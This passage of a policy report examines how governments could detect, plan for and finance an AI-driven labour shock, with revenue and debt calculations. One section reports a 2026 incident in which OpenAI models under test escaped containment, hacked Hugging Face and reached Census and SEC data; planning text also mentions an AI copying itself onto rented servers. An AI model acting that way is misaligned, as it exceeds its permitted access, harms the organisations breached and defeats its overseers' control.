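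None of these indicators identifies AI as the cause. This hardly matters for the first months of income support, since a laid-off accountant needs money whether AI or a recession caused the layoff. The cause matters later, because a temporary benefit suits a downturn but would run out if the change were permanent.

### Planning from capabilities instead of forecasts

Triggers determine when to act, but someone still has to decide what the government should be able to do at that point. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose deciding this without first forecasting which crisis will come, an approach they borrow from defense and homeland security.

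Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people spread without symptoms, and they were ineffective against COVID-19. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which excludes much of what advanced AI might do. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even the likeliest scenario will probably not arrive as predicted, so it is unwise to build a plan around one threat. Existing AI plans tend to cover a single danger in detail, such as loss of control over a model, and ignore the rest.

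They think it is easier to establish what a response would require. For example, officials can work out who would notice an AI model copying itself onto rented computers, which agency would be in charge and what legal power would allow the government to stop it, without knowing how likely the event is.

The method has four steps:

1. Build a library of scenarios. The paper uses four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class it sets three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looks for a scenario for each of the eight combinations.
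2. List capabilities. Each one pairs an action with a target, such as containing (the action) a deployed AI system (the target).
3. Rate every capability in every scenario. Raters first decide whether it applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
4. Choose a decision rule and see which capabilities pass. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability passes in a scenario if it applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for side effects. Other rules count only decisive capabilities, or only those needed in the worst cases.

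The register's 65 capabilities include detecting and verifying an incident, mobilizing institutions, acting jointly with other countries, and containing AI models, their deployment, computing power or infrastructure. Research staff rated only 13, each at most twice, so the results illustrate the method but are weak evidence about what governments need. Mobilizing institutions and joint international action ranked at or near the top under most rules. Raters judged that governments usually could not improvise 12 of the 13 during a crisis. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 were indispensable, so a government with only 11 of them could still fail.

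Two of the paper's recommendations cost little. A government should name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check its working relationships with AI companies, regulators and allies before it needs them. Chatham House, a British research institute that the paper cites, found that officials built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 rather than beforehand.

Job loss is not among the four threat classes. The researchers preferred crises with a clear starting event or tangible harm, and mass job loss may have no clear start. The method can still be extended to job loss by comparing how policies would perform in four possible futures: sudden AI layoffs, falling pay with few layoffs, an ordinary recession and a pandemic. The ability to pay people who aren't enrolled in any benefit program would help in all four. Retraining for office workers might help only in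 the recession, when there are jobs to return to, so the payment system would take priority.

But the test also exposes the method's most serious weakness. If every scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios works as a hidden forecast. Adding six versions of a slow transition, in which new jobs appear and few people lose their income, reverses the ranking although nothing has changed in the world. Retraining now passes in seven futures out of ten and emergency payments in four. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this problem and reply that declaring the features in advance at least makes the bias visible. They also report that most decision rules gave a similar ranking in their pilot, but that comparison used the same scenarios throughout, so it does not address the problem.

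A finance ministry also cannot use the ratings to decide how much to spend on each capability, because they only rank them. Choosing between a billion for payment systems and a billion for disease surveillance requires some estimate of the odds. The approach is best for finding gaps, especially those that are cheap to fix, such as the lack of a named lead agency. It sets no triggers for action, so a government would need those as well.

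### The IMF's rehearsal

An exercise can test whether people notice problems that a written plan leaves out. In December 2025 the IMF held a two-day workshop with the University of Virginia and used the second day to rehearse two versions of a rapid transition. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

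Between 45 and 50 people took part, about 30 of them IMF staff. The others came from the US Federal Reserve, Google DeepMind, universities and research groups including RAND. The participants worked in six groups, each with one scenario and a set of topics such as public finances, jobs or financial stability. They assumed in the first session that governments changed nothing, and in the second that governments responded.

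Both scenarios covered five years and assumed that AI reached the level of human experts in that time. This pace came from the heads of leading AI companies and was much faster than in most economic forecasts. In both scenarios, AI and robots could technically do most cognitive and physical work by the early 2030s. The scenarios differed only in how quickly societies adopted this technology.

In the baseline path, regulation, licensing rules, public resistance and infrastructure shortages slowed AI adoption. In 2027, investors lost faith in AI companies' projections. Young people bore more of the displacement than older workers, who kept more of their job security. Some discouraged workers left the labor force, so an unemployment trigger would no longer count them. In the runaway path, firms adopted AI with few restrictions, some operated with almost no employees, and robots built more robots.

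Public finances worsened in both paths, and more so in the runaway one. Income tax receipts fell with employment and wages, while social spending rose. Higher corporate taxes made up only part of the loss, because capital can move abroad and countries compete to attract it. Countries that import AI services faced the most fiscal pressure because they have few AI profits to tax. Insurance tied to employment became less effective just as more people needed help.

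To detect the shock, participants asked for near-real-time data on AI use, investment and exposed occupations in each country. They favored support that governments can expand quickly and that depends less on past employment. Universal basic income came up only for the more extreme cases. Participants preferred taxing economic rents (profits beyond what was needed to attract the investment) and individuals' capital income to a blunt tax on robots. They also wanted tax offices to use AI for enforcement and governments to invest in energy and computing.

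Barhoumi and colleagues give no figures for the lost revenue or the extra spending. The exercise could not have produced reliable ones, because the organizers assumed how the technology would progress and the participants judged the consequences themselves. It can show that informed people starting from the same shock find the same weak points, but not how likely the shock is or whether the favored policies would work.

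It also did not test whether governments would act. Participants could assume any responses they thought "likely or important," and a response such as a universal payment could be important but have no chance of passing a legislature. The list of institutions includes no finance ministry, benefits agency or national statistics office, the bodies that would have to detect a shock and pay people.

### RAND's exercises

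RAND has run many more rehearsals, mostly about security. Girven, who works on its Infinite Potential platform, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, which took more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. In each two-hour run, policymakers, researchers and people from industry act as senior US security officials and advise the president on how to respond. Girven says the crises have included economic disruption.

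*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario that opens with intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. An American company then claims to have already reached AGI and asks for government support. Participants had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and their advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted to act faster than the government's normal procedures allow.

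*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another scenario, in which rogue AI agents attack computer systems around the world. Participants chose incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Many thought current capabilities would be insufficient. They wanted faster analysis, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

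*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, reports that governments in the exercises relied on whatever information the AI developer chose to share, and that international negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis. The paper suggests using public funding and purchasing contracts as leverage to get more information. The same leverage could get labor ministries the usage data that developers now release at their own discretion.

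These are small groups of volunteers with two hours and no real consequences, so their choices are poor predictions of what a cabinet would do. The finding that groups needed to establish what had happened before choosing a response is more credible, because it recurred in scenarios that otherwise had little in common. Officials would face the same problem in a jobs shock, as they argued over whether AI or a recession was to blame.

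### The response to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 governments faced a real AI incident when two of OpenAI's most advanced models, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The company had publicly acknowledged this by July 22, as Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*.

The first official reaction took a day. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reported that the White House was monitoring the incident on July 23. The FBI declined to comment. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) noted calls for more transparency.

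Much of what the public learned next came from outside government or from OpenAI itself. On August 10, former officials and security experts warned that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open similar paths into federal networks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*). OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, showed that the company had missed or failed to act on warning signs weeks before the breach (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

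Congress opened a formal inquiry on September 10, 50 days after the acknowledgment, when Republican senator Josh Hawley began an investigation and demanded details from OpenAI. The same day, Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) adds that in 2024 a bipartisan Senate group had recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, and that Congress had done little about it since.

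Fifteen days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also reached data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website (DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). The public learned from the developer that government sites were involved, 65 days after the first acknowledgment.

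Agencies may have taken steps in private that the public dates don't reflect, and a congressional inquiry is slow by design. The episode is also an imperfect guide to economic policy because nobody had to design a benefit or find the money for one. But in some ways it was the easier case. Officials had a single event, a known victim and a company that admitted responsibility, whereas a firm that stops hiring because software now does the work has no duty to tell anyone.

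## What automation does to tax revenue

A government that noticed the shock and acted in time would still have to pay for its response, and most governments raise much of their money from taxes on wages. When a firm replaces a $100,000 employee with software, the $100,000 becomes profit for the firm, income for the software's seller or savings for customers. The effect on public revenue depends on how heavily the government taxes each of these.

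### The revenue equation

In its simplest form, the relationship is:

revenue = output × (labor tax rate × labor share + capital tax rate × capital share)

Suppose the labor share is 57 percent, the American figure for 2023, and the government takes 26 percent of labor income and 15 percent of capital income. Each rate is an average, the total tax collected on that kind of income divided by the total income of that kind. At these rates, taxes on labor income raise 14.8 percent of GDP and taxes on capital income raise 6.5 percent, for a total of 21.3 percent.

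In the illustrative shock, AI takes over work that earns 10 percent of all wages. At this labor share, those wages equal 5.7 percent of GDP. The revenue loss has a mild and a severe version:

- **Profit case.** The lost wages all become profit. The government loses 26 cents of tax on each dollar and gains 15, so revenue falls by 11 percent of 5.7, or about 0.6 percent of GDP. In a $30 trillion economy, that is roughly $190 billion a year.
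- **Price case.** Competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers. The government loses the 26 cents and gains nothing, so revenue falls by about 1.5 percent of GDP, or $440 billion.

Growth can make up the lost revenue. In the profit case, the government collects 20.6 cents per dollar of output after the shock instead of 21.3, so output has to grow about 3 percent to restore the original revenue. The price case requires more growth because GDP measured in dollars has shrunk by 5.7 percent, even though the country produces as much as before. Dollar GDP would have to grow about 7.5 percent from that lower level. Customers are better off, but a government cannot tax the money they save through lower prices unless they spend it on something else.

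The loss in the profit case depends on the gap between the tax rates on labor and capital. If the government taxed both equally, the loss would disappear. If it collected only 5 percent on capital, the loss would double to 1.2 percent of GDP. In a fast transition, the rate could be that low for a while, because employers withhold tax from wages every payday, while firms often pay tax on profits later. American law also lets firms deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it, so a firm that saves $10 million in wages and spends it on robots owes no extra tax that year.

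Re-employment has a larger effect on revenue than either tax rate. In the profit case, revenue recovers fully if displaced workers find new jobs at 42 percent of their old pay, because the government collects tax on those wages as well as on the new profits. In the price case, they would need to earn as much as before for revenue to recover fully.

### RAND's four scenarios

The most detailed American study of those two uncertainties is *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a RAND report published in August. Its four scenarios vary whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether firms sell AI at monopoly prices or at cost, which affects who captures the savings. The report applies these scenarios to a transition in which AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce and to a hypothetical economy in which AI displaces everyone.

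The table applies the revenue equation to the same four combinations for the 10 percent shock. It shows the change in revenue, as a percentage of the original GDP, once any search for new jobs is over. The figures are not RAND's simulation results.

| | AI sold at monopoly prices | AI sold at cost |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers find no new jobs | −0.6 | −1.5, or worse if other firms' profits also fall |
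| Displaced workers find jobs at similar pay | +0.9 | 0 |

Price and Suresh conclude that federal revenue is highly vulnerable, and their outlook is worse than the bottom row of the table. They expect a fiscal shock equivalent to a recession even if displaced workers find jobs at similar pay. The equation cannot show this shock because it compares only the start and the end. If the displaced workers each spent six months looking for a job, the government would lose about 0.7 percent of GDP in labor taxes that year. The workers would also spend less, which would hurt other businesses and further reduce federal and state revenue. In the Great Recession, federal revenue fell from about 18 percent of GDP in 2007 to under 15 percent in 2009, partly because of tax cuts. For displacement to cause a loss that large, the fall in spending would have to reduce revenue by much more than the lost labor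 taxes.

The treasury loses more if AI is sold at cost. Price and Suresh expect that if highly capable AI is available for little more than its running cost, AI-provided goods and services could undercut or replace many existing firms while earning almost no profit. The government would then lose profit taxes as well as wage taxes. In the worked example, a 10 percent fall in all capital income would add about 0.6 percent of GDP to the revenue loss. Falling prices could also shrink GDP and tax receipts in dollar terms even if real output held steady. The government would pay less for its purchases but still owe the same amount on its debts.

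The monopoly scenarios produce large profits to tax, but Price and Suresh find that corporate rates would need to roughly double to match the rates on labor. For the federal rate, that would mean going from 21 percent to about 42 percent. A government could replace the lost revenue with a smaller increase if it applied to all capital income. In the profit case, raising the capital rate from 15 to 16.3 percent would be enough. If AI took over all paid work and every wage became profit, revenue would drop from 21.3 to 15 percent of GDP, and a capital rate of 21.3 percent would restore it. These figures assume that nobody avoids the tax or invests less because of it. The corporate rate would have to rise by more because corporate tax misses a good deal of capital income, such as rent and the profits of unincorporated businesses.

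### How much federal revenue comes from labor

RAND has published two figures for the share of federal revenue that comes from labor. Price and Suresh report that individual income taxes and payroll taxes, both of which they describe as collected from labor income, made up 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024. Wenger's November 2026 brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, puts labor's share at about two-thirds.

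The 84 percent figure is probably higher because it counts all individual income tax, including tax on dividends, interest, capital gains and business profits. Individual income tax brings in about 49 percent of federal revenue, according to Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank* (2026), which leaves about 35 percent for payroll taxes. If taxes on labor supply two-thirds of federal revenue, then about 32 of the income tax's 49 percentage points come from pay and the other 17 from other income. Brookings estimates labor's share at about three quarters, based on 2023 data, which would mean that 40 of the 49 points come from pay.

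The lower figures are a better guide to the revenue at risk, because individual income tax would still apply to some of the income if AI moved it from wages to dividends and capital gains. The rates would often be lower, though, and capital gains would be taxed only when people sold their assets. Even a two-thirds loss is an upper limit that would be reached only if AI replaced all paid work.

Wenger also estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. That is at most 1 percent a year, which is slower than workers retire and far slower than a rapid transition.

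### The argument that the tax base is safe

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes technology-led growth, takes the opposing view in its May 2026 paper *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*. The paper examines how far the labor share would have to fall before the government collected less money than it does today.

The calculation starts with revenue of $4.7 trillion, a labor share of 57 percent and a tax rate on labor of 17 percent. The economy grows each year at its average rate for 2004 to 2024, about 4.5 percent including inflation. For each year, ITIF lowers the labor share one percentage point at a time and subtracts the lost labor tax, until revenue drops below its starting level. The first two columns below give ITIF's results. The others project revenue at the same growth rate to show the shortfall in each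 year.

| Year | Labor share at which revenue falls below $4.7 trillion | Revenue had the labor share held | Missing revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | $4.9 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| 2 | 47% | $5.1 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| 10 | 21% | $7.3 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

ITIF considers such falls close to implausible. Between the 1950s and 2023 the American labor share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent and fell by an average of only 0.1 percent a year. ITIF expects displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of automation. It also warns that shifting taxes onto capital in anticipation would discourage investment in AI and research.

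The last column of the table shows the argument's main weakness. Revenue that stays at $4.7 trillion for ten years does not pay for the same government, because public salaries, pensions and medical costs rise with wages and prices. By the time the labor share reached 21 percent, the treasury would collect over a third less than it otherwise would have, but ITIF would still count this as the point where erosion begins. Price and Suresh are concerned with losing revenue that labor would have supplied, so they can find a large loss where ITIF finds none.

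Much of the growth in the model is inflation. With 2 percent real growth, revenue in constant dollars would fall if the labor share dropped below about 55 percent in the first year, or 39 percent by the tenth. A drop to 39 percent would still be extraordinary, but it is much more plausible than a drop to 21 percent.

Another of ITIF's assumptions understates its case. The model subtracts the tax on lost wages but adds no tax on the profits that replace them. If the government collected 10 percent of those profits, the labor share would have to fall by about ten points in the first year instead of five.

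The speed of the shock determines whether it reaches ITIF's threshold. Losing 10 percent of the wage bill lowers a labor share of 57 percent to 51.3 percent. Revenue would fall below its starting level if this happened within one year, but if it took two years, ordinary growth would keep revenue above that level, although the government would still collect less than it had planned to spend. ITIF's historical average is little help in judging which is more likely, because it reflects a long period of slow change, whereas this technology could automate many occupations at once.

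### Whether growth would make up the loss

AI that displaces many workers would probably also raise output. In most advanced and emerging economies, tax revenue rises almost in proportion to productivity in the long run, according to a Brookings study described in Fortune (2026). That relationship comes from past growth, in which workers' pay rose along with output. It could weaken if the gains went mainly to capital.

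The gains also take time to build. Reason (2026) reports that productivity growth one percentage point faster than expected would add $143 billion to annual federal revenue in 2028 and $834 billion, or 1.8 percent of GDP, by 2036. The 2036 gain would cover either version of the illustrative loss, but the 2028 gain, about 0.4 percent of GDP, would not cover the loss even in the profit case. A country could therefore gain revenue over a decade and still run short in the years when most people lose their jobs.

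The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues are a stricter test because they combine growth with a falling labor share. The table shows the revenue equation's results for their output and labor shares at the start of 2030, with the same rates of 26 and 15 percent.

| Scenario | GDP against the no-AI path | Labor share | Revenue as a share of GDP | Revenue against the no-AI path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
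| No AI | 0 | 60.0% | 21.6% | 0 |
| Modest | +1.6% | 59.4% | 21.5% | +1% |
| Substantial | +8.3% | 56.1% | 21.2% | +6% |
| Extreme | +32.4% | 45.2% | 20.0% | +22% |

Revenue rises in every scenario, even though the government collects a smaller share of GDP. In the extreme scenario, it rises 13 percent even under ITIF's method, which taxes labor at 17 percent and doesn't tax the new profits. These results are the best evidence that automation need not bankrupt the state. In these scenarios, AI productive enough to displace a fifth of cognitive workers also creates a great deal of income to tax.

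As with compensating workers, the result depends on AI being that productive. At the extreme scenario's labor share, output must be at least 8 percent above the no-AI path for revenue to break even. The equation also assumes that the government can tax the new profits, but participants in the IMF's rehearsal expected this to be only partly possible.

### Why losing high earners costs more

The revenue lost when automation cuts pay depends on whose pay it cuts, which a single labor tax rate doesn't reflect. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes* estimates that the top fifth of American households will receive 55 percent of income in 2026 and pay 68 percent of federal taxes. Their average tax rate is 25.3 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for the bottom fifth. The same figures imply an average rate of about 14.5 percent for everyone outside the top fifth.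 At these average rates, a dollar of income lost by the top fifth costs the federal government about 1.7 times as much as a dollar lost by everyone else.

An example shows which taxes cause the difference. A single lawyer earning $400,000 and eight single clerks earning $50,000 each have the same total pay. Under the 2026 rules, they owe roughly these amounts in federal tax, counting the employer's half of payroll taxes:

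| | Income tax | Payroll taxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lawyer on $400,000 | $103,000 | $36,000 | $139,000 |
| Eight clerks on $50,000 each | $31,000 | $61,000 | $92,000 |

Income tax rates rise with pay, while the Social Security tax applies only to the first $184,500 of earnings. Replacing the lawyer therefore costs the government 50 percent more in total tax revenue than replacing the clerks, but Social Security loses more revenue when the clerks are replaced.

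Wenger expects lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals to be among those hit hardest, and Price and Suresh warn that losing such jobs would reduce revenue disproportionately. Revenue could fall even if total wages did not. If pay worth 10 percent of GDP moved from people who pay 30 percent in tax to people who pay 20 percent, revenue would drop by 1 percent of GDP. A similar shift occurs in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where cognitive workers lose pay and other workers gain it, so the 22 percent in the table above is probably too high.

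World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* finds that federal revenue rises when AI makes incomes more unequal, because progressive taxes collect more when income shifts to people who pay higher rates. This is compatible with RAND's result, because revenue rises when AI makes top lawyers more productive but falls when it replaces them.

So far, the signs of displacement are mainly among young people and in job openings, and new graduates pay relatively little tax. Revenue may therefore hold up well at first, and a finance ministry could wrongly conclude that it would also hold up if AI began to replace senior staff.

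### How the tax mix changes a country's exposure

The United States relies on a progressive income tax and payroll taxes. Brookings notes that consumption taxes play only a minor role at the federal level, unlike in the many advanced economies with a value-added tax (VAT), which businesses collect on sales at each stage of production. Germany raises well over a third of its tax revenue from social contributions on wages, while Denmark raises almost none that way.

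The next table compares three hypothetical countries that each raise about 21 percent of GDP in taxes and suffer the same 10 percent shock. In the profit case, laid-off workers would have spent 90 percent of their after-tax income, while shareholders spend 40 percent of theirs. In the price case, consumer spending falls in proportion to GDP.

| Main tax | Rates | Loss in the profit case, % of GDP | Loss in the price case, % of GDP |
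|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 30% on labor, 10% on capital | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Income, with equal treatment of pay and profit | 21.3% on both | 0 | 1.2 |
| Consumption | 19% on spending, 10% on labor and capital | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The payroll country loses most in both cases. Where payroll contributions fund unemployment insurance, as in Germany, the scheme would also lose income just as more people claimed from it. The income-tax country keeps its revenue in the profit case only because it taxes pay and profit equally, which few countries do.

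Consumption taxes offer more protection because people pay them on what they spend, wherever the money came from, but they still depend on people having money to spend. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* reports tax scholar Bret Bogenschneider's argument that replacing people with AI would also erode sales tax, VAT and property tax, since only humans pay them. This overstates the loss, because the owners of AI also buy houses and consumer goods. But shareholders save more of their income than clerks do, and many live abroad, so some of this revenue could still be lost.

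In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulate these effects for an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their analysis for the Windfall Trust, an organization that works on sharing the gains from AI, includes the gap between labor and capital taxes, profits that go to foreign AI companies, and benefits that reach consumers as lower prices or free services. Total revenue over ten years is roughly flat in the most favorable of their six scenarios and falls by 15 percent in the least favorable.

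Under the revenue equation, with output unchanged and the earlier tax rates, revenue would fall by that lower bound of 15 percent if AI displaced about half the wage bill and the government could tax all the resulting profits. If the profits went abroad or were lost to lower prices, displacing about a fifth of the wage bill would cause the same fall. A country that imports its AI could therefore lose as much revenue as one that owns the AI companies, even if it lost less than half as many jobs.

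Ieong and colleagues do not present their results as predictions, and they publish a simulator so that readers can change the assumptions. They expect some tax systems to be fairly resilient and others to come under more pressure than average. Adding relatively modest support for displaced workers raises the fiscal loss to as much as 28 percent, so in the worst case this support costs nearly as much as the lost revenue.

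## What happens to public debt and borrowing

A government that loses tax revenue while more people need support has to raise other taxes, cut other spending or borrow. In a fast transition it would probably borrow first, because it can sell bonds within days, while new taxes and cuts usually need legislation. How long it can keep borrowing depends on its existing debt, the interest it pays and how fast the economy grows.

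### The debt equation

Economists usually measure public debt as a percentage of GDP, because a larger economy can support a larger debt. The ratio changes from one year to the next as follows:

next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) − primary balance

The interest rate is the average the government pays on all its debt, including bonds it sold years ago. The growth rate refers to GDP, and both rates must either include inflation or exclude it. The primary balance is revenue minus all spending except interest, as a percentage of GDP. A negative balance, called a primary deficit, adds to the debt.

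Suppose a government owes 100 percent of GDP, pays 5 percent interest and has an economy growing at 4 percent. If it borrows only to pay the interest, its debt ratio rises to about 101 percent after a year, so it needs a primary surplus of about 1 percent of GDP to keep the ratio steady. At 3 percent interest, the ratio would fall to about 99 percent, and the government could run a primary deficit of about 1 percent of GDP every year without the ratio rising. The gap between the two rates, called the interest-growth differential, has a larger effect when debt is higher. If the government owed 200 percent of GDP, each percentage point of the gap would change the primary balance needed to keep the ratio steady by about 2 percent of GDP a year.

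### Five years of the illustrative shock

The illustrative shock would reduce tax revenue by 0.6 percent of GDP in the profit case and 1.5 percent in the price case. Supporting the displaced workers with about half of their lost wages would cost roughly another 2.9 percent. The deficit would therefore grow by 3.5 to 4.4 percent of GDP a year, or $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion in a $30 trillion economy. Over five years, this would add about 17.5 to 22 percent of GDP to the debt before interest. The US federal deficit, now about 6 percent of GDP, would rise to around 10 percent, close to its 2009 level, and stay there for all five years.

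The table adds interest on the debt. It assumes that government debt starts at 100 percent of GDP, the primary balance would otherwise be zero, and the economy grows 4 percent a year including inflation.

| Interest rate minus growth rate | Debt after five years, no shock | With the shock, profit case | With the shock, price case |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 point | 95% | 113% | 117% |
| 0 | 100% | 118% | 122% |
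| +1 point | 105% | 123% | 127% |
| +2 points | 110% | 128% | 133% |

The last column leaves out the 5.7 percent fall in dollar GDP, which biases its figures downward. If the interest rate equals the growth rate, including that fall would raise the final ratio from 122 to 129 percent.

Other assumptions make the table too pessimistic: the whole shock arrives in the first year, nobody finds new work for five years, and AI adds nothing to output. If everyone found a similar job after a year, most of the extra borrowing would end then.

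### Thirty years of faster growth

The most careful estimate of how AI growth would affect American debt is more favorable, though it covers a much longer period. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) starts from projections by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which forecasts the budget for Congress and which Elmendorf used to run. The CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. That projection includes a small boost from AI, and the paper's four scenarios add more.

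| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | – | – | – | – | 175% |
| 1. Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | +16% | 136% |
| 2. Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | +16% | 126% |
| 3. Lost jobs, some new ones | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | +16% | 126% |
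| 4. Permanent displacement | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | +35% | 126% |

Debt ends up 39 to 49 points lower than the CBO projects, but still well above today's level. It is lower in the second scenario than in the first because the federal government collects an average of 25.9 percent of the top fifth's income, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The third result is less informative because Dynan and colleagues did not estimate it separately, and it leaves out the extra benefits that people without work would claim.

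The fourth scenario has twice the productivity gain of the second but the same debt, because all the extra income goes to capital. Dynan and colleagues assume that half of this income comes from new investments earning ordinary returns, taxed at 10 percent, and half from existing assets and exceptional profits, taxed at 28 percent. They lower the average rate from 19 percent to 15 to allow for evasion. If well-paid workers shared in the gains, the higher tax rate would reduce debt by 94 points instead of 49, leaving it below today's level.

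### Why much of the gain may be illusory

Of the 39-point improvement in the first scenario, 30 points come from spending growing more slowly than GDP. Another 7 come from the existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, after subtracting the cost of higher interest rates. Revenue accounts for only 2 points because tax receipts rise roughly in line with GDP and so hardly change as a share of it.

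Some of this follows from current law. Social Security raises payments to existing retirees in line with prices, so they fall behind workers when wages grow faster than prices. Some follows from the CBO's methods, which assume that faster growth does not change Medicare spending in the first ten years. Dynan and colleagues also let discretionary spending, the part Congress sets each year, rise only with inflation over the first decade. By 2056 this spending is down to 4.5 percent of GDP, compared with 6.1 percent in 2025.

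Congress has rarely let spending fall relative to GDP in this way. For decades, neither revenue nor spending outside the largest benefit programs has shown a trend relative to GDP, which is why Dynan and colleagues call the improvement potentially "partly illusory." If Congress raised all spending except interest in line with GDP, the 30 points would disappear and debt in the first scenario would reach about 166 percent of GDP. A richer country could choose to let government shrink relative to the economy, but that would be a decision to spend less, which faster growth would only make easier.

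The 30-year path is also a poor guide to a rapid transition. The fourth scenario spreads job losses over three decades, at about 0.2 percent of the workforce a year, which retirements could absorb. The 39-point improvement averages 1.3 points a year and comes mostly in later decades, since GDP is only 5 percent higher after ten years. The illustrative shock adds 3.5 to 4.4 points a year from the start, so a country could struggle to borrow in 2031 even if it were on course for lower debt in 2056.

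Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, model the next ten years and find that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could reduce annual deficits from roughly 6 to 2 percent of GDP. Effects specific to AI could then offset more than half of that reduction, through longer lives that raise pension costs, people leaving work and claiming support, lighter taxes on capital, higher interest rates and an arms race.

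The Yale Budget Lab, a research center, projects a smaller deficit if productivity grows 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the past decade. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) explains that this projection assumes full employment and a fairly gradual move of workers into new jobs. Neither assumption would hold in a rapid transition.

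### How interest rates could rise before growth does

If people expect AI to make the economy much larger, borrowing could become more expensive before any growth arrives. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) explains that people who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and some will want to borrow against their future income. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. Fear that AI will cause human extinction has the same effect, because people who don't expect to live to spend their savings also have less reason to save.

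The standard formula, leaving out uncertainty about growth, is:

real interest rate = impatience + (expected growth of consumption ÷ willingness to shift spending between years) + yearly risk of extinction

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. If impatience is 1 percent, willingness to shift consumption over time is 1 and there is no extinction risk, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent. If people came to expect 5 percent growth, the real rate would rise to 6 percent, even if the economy were still growing at 2 percent.

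Chow and colleagues test the link with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, whose yields measure real rates directly. Higher real rates preceded faster GDP growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap, so the data contain few independent observations, but the researchers also find the link when they compare changes in long-term growth forecasts with changes in rates.

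In the debt equation, this channel raises the interest rate years before it raises growth. Governments that must refinance soon pay the higher rate first. Nearly 30 percent of the debt of Spain and the Group of Seven (G7) large rich economies matures within a year, according to AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026). For a government that owes 100 percent of GDP, refinancing that share at rates two percentage points higher would cost 0.6 percent of GDP a year, which equals the entire revenue loss from the illustrative shock in the profit case.

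Countries that do not share in the growth could fare worse, because they would still pay higher world interest rates. CRFB's *IMF Warns of Risks from Rising Debt* reports an IMF estimate that when the United States sells more debt than investors expected, each rise in its borrowing costs lifts rates elsewhere by 80 to 90 percent as much. If Washington borrowed heavily to support displaced workers, other governments' borrowing costs would therefore rise too. *Advanced-economy bond yields are lifting borrowing costs for developing countries* (Salvador, 2026) reports that many developing countries already face higher financing costs, even where investors have become less worried about the borrowers themselves.

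### What bond markets imply now

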